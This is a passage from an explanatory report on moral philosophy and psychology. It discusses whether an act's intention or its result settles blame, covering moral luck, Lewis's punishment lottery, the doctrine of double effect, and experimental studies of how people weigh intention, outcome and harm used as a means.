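5. So it makes no sense to ask how much each of them contributes.

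Abelard would reject the first premise, because he thought a man fully resolved to do wrong had already sinned. Even if we accept that premise, the fourth doesn't seem true. We never see a colour without a shape, but we can see that two squares of the same size differ in colour. Similarly, we can look for two acts that have the same movements and results and differ only in intention.

We have already met several such pairs. Abelard's two hangmen hang the same criminal, Gould's Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber fly the same raid, and Lillehammer's bully tells the same embarrassing story as a tactless friend. In *Man's Ultimate End*, Aquinas says that killing a man for the sake of justice and killing him out of anger are one natural kind of act but two moral kinds. If two acts match in everything but intention, and one is morally worse, the difference is due to the intention. We can likewise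 find what the result contributes by keeping the intention the same, as in Grace's murder and her failed attempt, where her friend dies only in the murder.

A defender of the unity of acts can reply that the two hangmen perform different acts, a just execution and an act of revenge. That may be the best way to describe the case, but it doesn't answer the objection. If the acts differ in kind only because the hangmen have different aims, we have still isolated the aim. It makes no difference whether we say that the aim changes the verdict directly or by changing the kind of act.

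He does better to point out, with Bratman, that the pairs match only because nothing happens to test the agents' intentions. An intention is partly a readiness to act differently if things change, so people with different intentions seldom do the same things for long. This explains why intention and result seem inseparable in ordinary life, and why Mozi wanted to know more about the two sons. But it still allows the two to be separated on a single occasion, and we often have to judge what someone did just once.

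The defender's last reply is that even if we can isolate an intention, we can't judge whether the act was permissible from the intention alone or the result alone. The comparative version of the doctrine of double effect illustrates this. Under our earlier made-up thresholds, an act that causes a death as a side effect must save at least three lives to be permissible, and one that causes a death as a means must save at least fifteen.

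| People saved | One death as a side effect | One death as a means |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | Permissible | Wrong |
| 20 | Permissible | Permissible |

We can't tell whether the act was permissible if we know only that the agent intended the death, or only that the act saved five people. But intention has a fixed weight in this example, because it always adds twelve to the number of lives the act must save to be permissible. So we can need both facts to reach a verdict even if each has a definite weight.

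There is also some reason to doubt that an intention always carries the same weight. Trying to make someone lose is proper if she is your opponent at chess, but a betrayal if she is your partner at bridge. Trying to mislead someone is part of poker, but wrong in a conversation with a friend. A matched pair shows how much an intention matters in that setting, and we shouldn't assume that it matters as much elsewhere.

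So the claim that we can't evaluate intention and result separately is the only one of the three that is even partly true. We can tell the two apart in thought, and Anscombe had to do so to sort an act's descriptions. One can vary while the other stays fixed, although nobody can act to get a result she is sure her act won't produce. We often need to know both to say whether an act was permissible, but not always, because, as Aquinas said, a single defect is enough to make an act bad.

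Even this much depends on accepting something like double effect, or at least some of the judgements about cases that support it. The unity of acts doesn't establish double effect, since a consequentialist can agree with everything Anscombe says about descriptions and still judge every act under the description that mentions its consequences.

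## Luck in how acts turn out

When two acts match in everything but their results, any difference in how we should judge them must come from the results. Chance often produces such pairs. Suppose two drivers neglect to have their brakes checked. A child runs out in front of one, who can't stop in time and kills her. The other drives home along an empty road. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *Moral Luck* (1979), says that the first driver will blame himself for the death, though he would have blamed himself only slightly for neglecting the brakes if no child had appeared.

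The conflict lies between three claims:

1. We should judge people only for what they control.
2. How an act turns out is partly beyond the agent's control.
3. How an act turns out can rightly change how we judge the agent.

Without the word "rightly", the third claim would be only that results *do* change our judgements, and we could accept all three claims and admit that we often judge badly. As stated, the three can't all be true. Nobody denies the second, so we have to give up the first or the third, or interpret them in a way that removes the conflict. Philosophers call the apparent dependence of moral judgement on things outside the agent's control moral luck.

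Neither driver intended harm, but both were careless. Anyone who thinks intention settles blame therefore has to widen the claim to cover faults like carelessness.

### Why our feelings follow results

Adam Smith described the same conflict more than two centuries earlier, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He divides an action into an intention, a bodily movement and its consequences. The movement can't deserve praise or blame, because someone who shoots a bird and someone who shoots a man both pull a trigger. The consequences can't either, because they depend on fortune, which leaves only the intention. Smith thought everybody accepts this rule in general but hardly anybody follows it in particular cases.

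Adam Smith traced the influence of luck on our moral judgments to the way gratitude and resentment work. Pain makes us angry at whatever caused it, even a stone, though we soon see this is silly. We also feel some gratitude towards objects that help us, so a sailor who escaped a shipwreck on a plank would seem unnatural if he later burned it. To be a complete object of resentment, someone must have caused pain, be able to feel pain, and have acted from an intention we disapprove of. A man who shoots at his enemy and misses had the intention but caused no pain, so we resent him less. A careless person who kills somebody had no such intention but caused great pain, so we resent him more than his carelessness deserves.

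Smith's example of carelessness is a man who throws a large stone over a wall into a public street without looking. He deserves some punishment even if the stone hits nobody. If it killed a passer-by, the old law of Scotland allowed his execution, which Smith thought excessive but not wholly at odds with our feelings. Executing him when the stone had hurt nobody would shock us, although his folly would be the same.

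Smith believed that nature gave us these feelings for our own good. If we resented bad designs as much as bad deeds, courts would become inquisitions into people's thoughts. If we admired kind wishes as much as kind deeds, we might be content with wishing. And the dread of hurting someone by accident makes us careful. The argument about inquisitions explains less than it seems to, since a man who fires and misses has done much more than think, and Smith himself wanted the death penalty for attempted murder. The other two arguments show at most that the feelings are useful, and Smith never claimed that they were accurate. He thought that what a person deserves depends on the intention, even though the result determines how strongly we feel about it.

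### Nagel's problem

Nagel did not think we could dismiss these judgements as mere feelings. Suppose someone carelessly leaves a baby in the bath with the water running. As she runs upstairs, she knows that if the baby has drowned she has done something awful, and that if it hasn't she has only been careless. She judges this before she knows the outcome, so she isn't just reacting to the sight of a dead child.

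He suggested that for careless acts and failed attempts, our judgements of blame seem to follow the product of the fault and the seriousness of the result. The table compares this product with a simple sum and a modified product, using made-up numbers.

| | Fault | Harm | Fault × harm | Fault + harm | Fault × (1 + harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driver, child dies | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
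| Careless driver, empty road | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Careless driver, child dies | 2 | 9 | 18 | 11 | 20 |

The sum gives the careful driver more blame than the careless one who hurts nobody, which is absurd. The simple product avoids this but gives no blame to the careless driver on the empty road. The formula in the last column avoids both mistakes, so it describes our judgements better. It doesn't justify them, since the two careless drivers' scores, 2 and 20, differ only because of where a child happened to be.

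Nagel's main argument is that we can't remove luck from moral judgment by judging the fault and ignoring the result, because luck affects the fault as well. An officer in a concentration camp might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power, and a German who moved to Argentina on business in 1930 might have become such an officer if he had stayed. People don't choose to have an envious or cowardly temperament, and even their choices have causes that began before they were born. If we subtract everything a person didn't control, what remains to judge shrinks to "an extensionless point". Abelard thought it insane that robbers could make a man less good by stealing the money he meant to spend on the poor, but the man's generous temperament was also a matter of luck.

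We might instead drop the first claim and say that control matters less than we thought. Nagel replied that we don't hold the claim as a theory that a few awkward cases could refute, because each time we notice a new way in which someone lacked control, we feel again that it counts in their favour. He concluded that in a sense the problem has no solution. From the inside we see ourselves as doing things, but from the outside our acts are just events, which we can't blame.

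### The lorry driver's regret

Some of our feelings about results are distinct from blame. Bernard Williams, in an essay that Information Philosopher reprints, imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, even a passenger in the cab, and Williams calls his feeling *agent-regret*. Other people will rightly try to persuade the driver that he couldn't have prevented the accident, but they would have doubts about a driver who was too easily persuaded.

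Williams offers a test to tell agent-regret from the thought that somebody ought to pay for the damage. If your unease would end once an insurer had compensated the victim and someone else had paid the premiums, you were thinking only about who should bear the cost. The lorry driver's unease would remain, and he may want to do something for the family even though nothing can make up for the loss. Smith had described the same state of mind in a man who kills someone by pure accident. The man feels "piacular, though not guilty", meaning that he has something to atone for, and if the dead man's family is poor he takes them under his protection.

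The lorry driver isn't to blame, so his case doesn't show that results affect blame, and for that reason Nagel doesn't yet count it as moral luck. But it does show that a result can matter to a person in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised January 2025) describes Susan Wolf's view that there is an unnamed virtue in taking responsibility for the consequences of what we do even when we are not responsible for them. Like generosity, it involves giving more than justice requires. If Wolf is right, the careless driver who kills should feel much worse than the one who gets home, though he need not be more to blame. The legal philosopher Michael Moore objects that once we admit he should blame *himself* more, we have no good reason to deny that he is more to blame.

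Williams also thought that a result could justify a decision. He imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family in distress so that he can paint. If the painter turns out to have no gift, he was wrong to go. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him from painting, he will never know whether he was wrong. Nagel replied that if success doesn't allow Gauguin to justify himself to others, his feelings about his success need not be moral ones. Nagel seems right about blame, because Gauguin's children have the same complaint against him however good his paintings are.

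### Results as evidence

The simplest way to reject the third claim is to say that we treat a result as evidence of the fault behind it. Suppose half of all would-be murderers are in earnest and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half are half-hearted and succeed 40% of the time. Of 100 attempts, 60 succeed and 40 fail. People in earnest make 40 of the successful attempts but only 10 of the failed ones. A judge who knew only whether the victim died would have good reason to think worse of an attacker who succeeded. Similarly, a crash is a sign that a driver's brakes were bad.

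But this doesn't explain our judgments when we have better evidence. If a mechanic finds that both cars had equally worn brakes, we learn nothing more about the drivers' carelessness from the child's death, yet many of us still feel that the driver who killed her is more to blame. Defenders of this reply have to say the feeling is a habit that persists when the reason for it is gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments that give them some support, in which people who compared two such drivers side by side tended to blame both equally.

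David Enoch points out that we already judge some decisions apart from their results. When a basketball coach decides who will take the last shot of a tied game, whether she decides well depends on what she knows about her players, and a miss doesn't turn a good decision into a bad one. If we should judge the drivers in this way, their blame depends only on their fault. The result is then only evidence of the fault, and we no longer need it once we know what the fault was.

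### To blame for more, or more to blame

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman gives results a larger role. He accepts that the driver who kills is to blame for a death and the other driver is not. But he distinguishes the *scope* of responsibility, what we are responsible for, from its *degree*, how responsible we are. Luck in results changes only the scope, so the driver who kills is to blame for more things but is no more blameworthy than the other driver. *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility* (Rolffs 2023) quotes Zimmerman as saying that degree "counts for everything, scope counts for nothing" when we evaluate people.

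Zimmerman applies the distinction to other kinds of luck. In his example, George kills Henry for insulting him. Georg would have killed Henrik for the same reason, but Georg is deaf and never heard the insults. Zimmerman holds that Georg is exactly as much to blame as George, although there is nothing that he is to blame *for*. On this view, all of us may be gravely to blame because of what we would have done in situations we never faced. Nathan Hanna objects with the case of Jenny, who grew up in an isolated utopia and so never developed the strength to resist tyranny. She would have collaborated with the Nazis if she had lived under them, but it is hard to believe that she is as guilty as someone who actually collaborated.

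One can accept Zimmerman's distinction for results without following him this far. Rolffs agrees that, in one sense, luck in results doesn't change how much someone is to blame, but holds that scope matters. He compares an assassin who shoots Fred dead with a brain in a vat, connected to a perfect simulation, that believes it has done the same. Even if they are equally to blame, only the assassin has to confess to Fred's murder and should pay for the funeral. Scope matters to victims too. A man whose house burns down needs to know whether it was an accident or arson, to learn whether anyone owes him compensation and to understand what has happened to him. Rolffs concludes that we have two concepts of responsibility. One applies to what we will, and luck in results doesn't affect it. The other applies to our actions and their results, and luck affects both its scope and its degree.

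This makes sense of the idea that intention, or fault more generally, determines blame while the result determines something else. Both drivers should get their brakes repaired, but only the one who killed the child owes her parents an apology and whatever amends he can make.

Matt Talbert (2024) further argues that results don't affect the degree of blame. Suppose two assassins shoot a man, and either bullet would have killed him. In another case, it takes both bullets to kill him. Philosophers disagree about in which case the assassins contributed more to the death, because they hold different theories of causation. Talbert finds it implausible that we must choose a theory of causation before we can say how blameworthy the assassins are. If we needn't, the size of their contribution doesn't affect how blameworthy they are, and so the death doesn't either. Someone who believes in moral luck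 could resist the last step by saying that blame depends on whether a person helped to cause the death, not on how much they contributed.

### Gambling with blame

Other philosophers keep the third claim and revise the first. Moore points out that a gunman who hits his target was in control of what he did, in the ordinary sense, even though he didn't control the wind. Michael Otsuka thinks that we can be to blame only if we could have avoided all blame. The careful driver who kills a dog that runs into the road had no such choice, so he isn't to blame. A reckless driver could have avoided blame by driving properly, so Otsuka says he may be more to blame if the risk he took turns out badly.

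This explains why the unlucky driver can't complain of unfair treatment. It is less clear why his loss should take the form of extra blame. If two people place the same foolish bet and only one loses, the loser ends up with less money, but both were equally foolish to bet.

Özbe (2026), in *Moral Luck, Blameworthiness and mens rea*, argues that luck in results can affect blame for carelessness without affecting blame for murder, rejecting the common assumption that it must matter in both or in neither. Of two drivers who text at the wheel, the one who hits a pedestrian is more to blame, because both took the moral risk of becoming more blameworthy if they harmed someone. But luck can't reduce the blame of an assassin who shoots and misses. If this is right, intention settles blame when the agent intends to kill, and results add to blame only when the agent was careless. One attraction of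 this view is that the assassin chose all of the harm, while the texting driver chose none of it. Still, the driver who hits no one took the same moral risk as the one who hits a pedestrian.

According to Demirtas's *Drawing a Line* (2025), the most popular position is that luck in results doesn't affect responsibility but other kinds of luck can. Critics think this position is unstable. Robert Hartman imagines three people who each intend to commit a murder. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird stops the bullet, and Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman argues that if luck makes Sneezy less to blame than Off-Target, it should also make Off-Target less to blame than Bulls-Eye. But we could reply that Sneezy is as much to blame as the other two. Abelard would have said so, since Sneezy was fully ready to kill and didn't hold back.

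### Lewis's lottery

If blame depends only on fault, and punishment should match blame, a failed attempt should carry the same penalty as a successful one, but the law seldom treats them equally. Smith noted that a thief caught with his hand in a pocket suffered only disgrace, but would have faced death if he had had time to take a handkerchief. American law still punishes attempted murder less severely than murder, although the Model Penal Code, a template for state laws, recommends punishing attempts as severely as completed crimes for at least some offences.

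The American philosopher David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), looks for a justification for punishing successful attempts more severely than failed ones. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. Dee hits and the state executes him, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. Deterrence can't justify the difference, because nobody who tries to kill makes a separate choice about whether to succeed. Success is also poor evidence that an attempt was wholehearted. Lewis says that even if older criminals turned out to be more wholehearted than young ones, it would still be unjust to punish people in proportion to their age.

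He then proposes a new justification. Suppose that we sentenced every would-be murderer to the same risk of death that he had imposed on his victim. Someone who gave his victim an 80% chance of dying would draw from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw would mean execution. Lewis changes this lottery in small steps:

- An official draws the straws before the trial.
- Winners get a short prison sentence, so that the trial still matters.
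- A re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies.
- The original crime serves as its own re-enactment, so the criminal loses if his actual victim dies.

The last step brings us to our present practice. Lewis thinks no step makes a difference to justice, so if the original lottery is just, our practice is too.

Whether the lottery is just depends on what we mean by treating people equally. Dee and Dum face the same odds, and we often accept a lottery as a fair way to hand out something we can't divide. But equally guilty people deserve to suffer equally, and one of the two men dies while the other goes free. Lewis couldn't settle whether our practice is just, and wrote, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

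On Lewis's account, Dee is no guiltier than Dum, and his victim's death affects his punishment only as the draw in a lottery would. This fits the claim that intention settles blame, but it doesn't seem to be why people want to punish murder more severely than attempted murder. Lewis mentions in a footnote that if the victim had exactly an even chance, the lottery would work just as well in reverse, with the criminal dying if his victim *lived*. That would be equally fair, but hardly anyone would accept it. Most people seem to think that Dee should suffer more because someone is dead.

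Perhaps they can think so without holding that Dee is more to blame. Mitchell Berman, in *Blameworthiness, Desert, and Luck* (2021), argues that both sides wrongly assume that results must affect blameworthiness and desert equally. He thinks these are distinct notions with different functions. If so, Dee might deserve a heavier punishment than Dum while being equally blameworthy. But anyone who says this still has to explain how a bullet's path could change what a person deserves.

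## How people weigh intention and result

Cushman suspected that people can think two acts equally wrong and still want to punish them differently. He introduced his experiments with the example of Hal and Peter, who drink beer in a bar, drive home drunk on icy roads and lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree, and in Massachusetts he can expect a $250 fine. Peter hits a young girl and faces between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. Their acts seem equally wrong, but few of us would only fine Peter or imprison Hal for years.

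### Four questions about one act

Besides the questions about wrongness and blame, Cushman asked two others about his stories, such as the one about Jenny welding metal with her partner. Each visitor to a website answered one of the four questions, and 160 people answered each question. The table shows how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained. The rest comes from chance and combinations of the factors.

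| Question | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should we punish her? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People treated "wrong" and "forbidden" almost as the same question, and results affected punishment about as much as they affected blame. But these percentages don't measure how much weight people give to results in general, because they depend on how much the versions of each story differed. If Jenny's partner had died instead of burning his hand, the percentages in the last column would probably have been larger.

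Beliefs mattered more than desires in answers to all four questions. People thought it worse for Jenny to weld the metal expecting to burn her partner, though she didn't want to, than to weld it wanting to burn him but not believing that she would. This seems to fit Sidgwick's view of foreseen harm, but it isn't evidence against the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine condemns Jenny even if the burn is only a side effect, because finishing a sculpture isn't a serious enough reason to burn someone's hand.

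### The poppy seeds and the hazelnuts

Cushman then changed the stories so that the harm always happened but the agent didn't always cause it. In one version, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time, but then picks up another hot piece and burns himself. Jenny acts just as she did in the story where he escaped unhurt. People thought she deserved much less blame and punishment than when she caused the burn, but judged her behaviour only slightly less wrong.

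Cushman tested this again with a story about two runners. Brown believes that his rival Smith is fatally allergic to poppy seeds and sprinkles some on Smith's salad. Smith has no such allergy. In one version he is unharmed, and in the other he dies because the salad happened to contain hazelnuts, to which he is allergic. With 200 people reading each version, 19.5% wanted no prison sentence for Brown when Smith lived, and 34.5% wanted none when the hazelnuts killed him. When Cushman repeated the experiment with 100 people for each version, the figures were 16% and 45%. People who did want to send Brown to prison chose similar sentences in both versions.

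It is hard to think of a moral principle that would excuse Brown because of the hazelnuts. Cushman thinks we judge by two psychological processes. In one we start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other we start from an act and consider the agent's state of mind. When there is a death, some people trace it to the hazelnuts without considering what Brown was trying to do. When nobody dies, they have no cause to look for, so they judge Brown by his intention.

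Other experiments fit this account. In *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments*, the agent's intention affected punishment more when the agent had caused the harm. In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, people punished someone who caused harm by accident less if he had acted in a group than if he had acted alone, but they punished failed attempts equally in both cases. This makes sense if group members share responsibility for causing a harm but each has his own bad intention.

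Cushman also cites a brain-imaging study that he carried out with Young and colleagues in 2007. They found signs of mental conflict when people judged accidents but not when they judged the other cases. The two processes should disagree about accidents, because the agent caused harm but meant none. Another study, *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, found that passing a weak electric current through the scalp, over an area involved in thinking about other people's minds, changed how much an agent's beliefs affected people's moral judgements. These findings help to explain how we reach a verdict on an accident, but evidence that two processes conflict doesn't establish which of them we should trust.

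### One mistake with two endings

The two-process account may leave out negligence. Nobes and colleagues (2023) point out that most researchers have varied only the intention and the outcome, and have given negligence too little attention. People who blame someone for an accident may think she should have been more careful.

In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) tested this with a story like Nagel's about the baby in the bath. Anna tells her two-year-old son to stand by the bath while she answers the phone, and comes back five minutes later to find him drowned. Beth does the same and finds her son standing where she left him. Each of 566 people read about one of the mothers and judged either how wrong she had been or how much punishment she deserved, on a scale from 1 to 7. Anna scored 6.00 for wrongness and Beth 5.17. For punishment, Anna scored 4.60 and Beth 3.15.

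The same people thought that Anna and Beth had known equally little about what would happen. But those who read about Anna put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read about Beth, and were more inclined to think that Anna should have realised the danger. This looks like hindsight bias, our tendency to think that whatever happened was likely all along.

Readers who see both stories can easily notice that the mothers took the same risk, so the researchers showed both to another 95 people. They did the same with a pair of toymakers who use untested paint from a supplier with a history of lead contamination. One toymaker's puppets poison three children, and the other's are safe. The table shows how many people gave the lucky and the unlucky agent identical ratings.

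| | The two mothers (95 people) | The two toymakers (320 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 89% | 89% |
| Permissibility | 96% | 90% |
| Blame | 87% | 83% |
| Punishment | 64% | 55% |

Of those who compared the mothers, 36% gave them different punishments but only 13% assigned them different blame, so at least 23% blamed them equally and punished them differently. These people agree with Berman that deserved punishment need not match blame.

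Kneer and Machery conclude that the problem of moral luck hardly arises, because very few people believe on reflection that luck in results affects blame. That seems too strong. Nagel claimed to describe how we judge, and these findings are good evidence that many of us don't judge that way after comparing the cases. But a philosopher like Moore, who has compared such cases for years and still thinks that results matter, is offering an argument, and he could be right even if most people disagree. The study's format may also have encouraged people to answer consistently, since they read two nearly identical stories in a row, always with the unlucky one first.

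Kneer and Machery's findings also conflict with Cushman's on blame. Judgments of blame resembled judgments of punishment in his experiments, but resembled judgments of wrongness in theirs. The wording may be part of the reason, since Cushman asked how much *blame* an agent deserved and Kneer and Machery asked how *blameworthy* she was. Cushman suggested this explanation to them, and they mention unpublished findings by other researchers that support it.

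In their 2026 review, Kupfer and colleagues accept that judgements of carelessness explain much of the effect of results on blame, but think results still have some direct effect, especially on punishment. They suggest that the same judgements may also explain age differences. Three-year-olds often blame accidents as much as deliberate harm, and people between about 60 and 90 condemn accidents more than younger adults do. Both groups may give more weight than other people do to whether someone was careful enough.

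### Ten societies

Nearly everyone in these experiments was from the West. In the largest comparison across cultures, summarised in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and colleagues (2016) asked people in ten societies to judge the same stories about wrongs such as battery, theft and poisoning a well. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave more weight to the agent's state of mind than people in the eight small-scale societies, where kinship ties are dense and groups take more responsibility for their members. But in every society the weight varied from one story to another, so the ten don't divide neatly into those that care about intentions and those that don't.

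A study in Fiji helps to explain the difference. McNamara and colleagues compared indigenous Fijians on Yasawa Island with Fijians of Indian descent and with North Americans. The Yasawa islanders judged accidents most harshly. But when the researchers first prompted people to focus on thoughts, the islanders' judgements changed the most. They could evidently consider intentions, but seem not to do so by default. Anthropologists have reported that people in some Pacific societies believe nobody can really know what is in another person's mind.

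Abelard let human courts judge deeds because people can't see into one another's minds. People who judge mainly by results may do so for a similar reason, disagreeing with us about how much we can find out about intentions and not about whether a bad intention would matter if we knew of it. The experiments don't test this directly, because each story tells people what the agent was thinking. Someone who is used to doubting such claims may doubt them in an imaginary case too.

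Newer research suggests that intention matters as much when people judge disgusting acts as when they judge harmful ones. *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains* revisits experiments in which Young and Saxe found that innocent intentions excuse disgusting acts less. People thought it worse to commit incest unknowingly with a long-lost sibling than to accidentally poison a cousin whose peanut allergy nobody had mentioned. Kupfer and colleagues report that the difference disappears when people get the same information about intention in both kinds of story, even in Iran, where purity is an important value. They think the earlier view confused disgust with moral judgement. If we saw one person stab another, we would be horrified whether or not it was an accident, but we would judge an accidental stabber very differently from a deliberate one.

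### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Defenders of double effect often appeal to the trolley cases. In one typical study, 85% approved of turning the trolley onto the side track and 12% approved of pushing a man into its path. But pushing the man both uses his death as a means and requires the agent to touch him, while turning the trolley with a switch does neither.

One way to separate intention from physical contact is to compare the loop case with a version that has a boulder on the loop behind the man. Nobody touches him in either case, but the boulder would stop the trolley without him, so his death is a side effect rather than the means of stopping it. The results have been inconsistent. In two studies, approval was 14 and 16 percentage points higher with the boulder. In two others, approval was the same with or without it, at 89% and 77%.

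*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants in total. The table gives the average gap between judgements of harm as a means and harm as a side effect, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gap of 0.99 would be about 1.5 points and a gap of 0.41 about 0.6.

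| | Harm as a means involves personal contact | No personal contact |
|---|---|---|
| The same people judged both kinds of case | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Different people judged each kind | 0.99 | 0.41 |

Studies with yes-or-no answers also found a difference in cases without physical contact. If half of people approved of a harm as a means, a difference of this size would imply that about 69% would approve of the same harm as a side effect. So the distinction affects people's judgements, but much less than the contrast between the switch and bridge cases suggests.

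In one of the three interpretations Feltz and May consider, a sceptic could say that we react to violence, and that using someone as a means matters only because it is part of a typical violent act. This doesn't explain why using someone as a means still has a small effect when there is no physical contact, including in some stories where the only damage is to property. In one of these, bleach is spreading towards five rare books, and people mind less if you divert it onto a sixth book than if you use someone's book to divert it.

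Defenders of double effect could instead say that pushing a man makes us *notice* that we are using him, but is no part of our reason for judging the act wrong. In the same way, we need our eyes open to see that an apple is red, but having them open is no part of our reason for thinking that it is red. But defenders have usually thought the distinction easy to see, even when nobody touches anybody.

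Feltz and May also consider intermediate positions. One is that the distinction matters a great deal to some people and not at all to others. If the gap were 1 for half of the participants and 0 for the rest, the average would be 0.5, roughly what the studies found. Another is that the distinction matters only for certain kinds of wrong. In experiments on euthanasia, Feltz found that it made no difference whether a doctor brought about a death as a means or as a side effect. Whether the patient had asked to die mattered most.

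Greene and colleagues found in 2009 that people's moral judgements depend on both what the agent intends and whether she uses her own physical force on the victim. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) built on this work in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, running trolley experiments in Eastern, Southern and Western countries. People in all three groups objected to personal force. It was unclear whether using someone as a means makes personal force seem worse in the Eastern and Southern groups, because the result depended on which participants were excluded. The study also found no strong link between these judgements and how collectivist a society is. The best evidence for a universal reaction therefore concerns personal force, which the doctrine of double effect doesn't mention.

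### The chairman

All these experiments are based on the assumption that people first work out what the agent intended and then judge the act. Joshua Knobe, an American philosopher and psychologist, found evidence that people's judgement of an act also influences what they think the agent intended. In his best-known story, which *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reprints, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. In a second version, the programme will help the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent.

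Most people said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally in one version but did not help it intentionally in the other. His attitude is the same in both versions, and both effects are side effects as this report uses the term. In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Knobe argues that our moral judgements influence how we understand other people's minds and causation.

The agent's character can have a similar influence. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a driver speeding home to hide either an anniversary present or cocaine causes an accident. People attributed worse states of mind, such as recklessness, to the driver hiding cocaine, although the accidents were the same.

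This could be a serious problem for the doctrine of double effect, because it suggests that what Delaney called backsolving is part of how people ordinarily decide what someone intended.

But Knobe's result may have a less damaging explanation. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* suggests that emotion isn't responsible, and *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust* reports that children also show the pattern when the effects aren't morally bad. In the three experiments of *Unjustified side effects were strongly intended* (2017), with 660 participants, people called a harm more intentional when the agent had no good reason for causing it. They may be using "intentionally" to mean that the chairman had a choice and knowingly chose the harm, which is close to what Roughley calls accepting it. If so, they are answering a slightly different question from the one the doctrine depends on.

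The trolley cases also seem free of the problem. Feltz and May note that people call a death on the side track less intentional than one that stops the trolley, even though both deaths are bad. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effects also influences non-moral judgements. They think it affects moral judgements mainly by changing what we take the agent to have intended. If so, people in these cases do work out the intention before they make the moral judgement.

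### From what people think to what is right

A survey alone cannot show that an act is permissible. Even if 85% of people approve of turning the trolley, they could all be mistaken. But philosophers often argue from what "we" think, and Feltz and May point out that defenders of double effect have commonly relied on its ability to explain firm, commonsense intuitions. Experiments can test whether an intuition is common and firm, and whether it depends on the feature that the philosopher says it does.

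Many moral intuitions are less firm than they feel. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pools 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same outcome in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. When different people read each description, their judgements differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average. This is slightly more than the 0.41 difference between judgements of harm as a means and harm as a side effect when there is no personal contact. It would be odd to base a moral principle on a difference that a change of wording can match, unless we have some other reason to believe the principle.

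Critics have also tried to discredit intuitions by showing where they come from. Joshua Greene, an American psychologist, argues that people tend to reach consequentialist verdicts when they think slowly, which suggests that the opposing intuitions are quick reactions. His theory predicts that distracting or rushing people makes their verdicts less consequentialist. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 results from 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant. Even a clear effect would not have shown that the quick verdicts were wrong, since we often recognise cruelty immediately.

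People who treat shared intuitions as evidence have a good reply to the complaint that intuitions prove nothing. Every moral theory, including consequentialism, has to start from some judgement that it can't prove. Smart started from benevolence towards everyone, and Jackson relied on our certainty that Jill should give her patient the safe drug. On this view, an intuition is like an observation. It can be mistaken, but we correct it by looking again more carefully. Kneer and Machery make a similar point about grammar. "The horse raced past the barn fell" sounds wrong at first, but on reflection we see that it is a grammatical sentence about a horse that somebody raced past a barn.

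If intuitions that survive reflection are better evidence, the experiments support some intuitions more than others. The feeling that luck affects blame mostly disappears when people compare a lucky agent with an unlucky one. The feeling that causing harm as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect may become clearer when people compare the two. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, people who rated wrongs such as theft and pollution on a scale distinguished means from side effects in only about half of the cases. When people had to choose which was worse, they chose the harm caused as a means for every kind of wrong in the study. But a forced choice can make a slight preference look like a firm conviction. Kneer and Machery's participants could rate the two agents equally, so a fair comparison would also need to let people rate means and side effects equally.

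Even if people everywhere firmly condemned harm more when it was done on purpose, questionnaires would not settle the main dispute, because both sides would expect the same answers. A defender of double effect would say that people have noticed something true about intention. Bentham could reply that people have more to fear from someone who harms on purpose, and so have learned to condemn him more.
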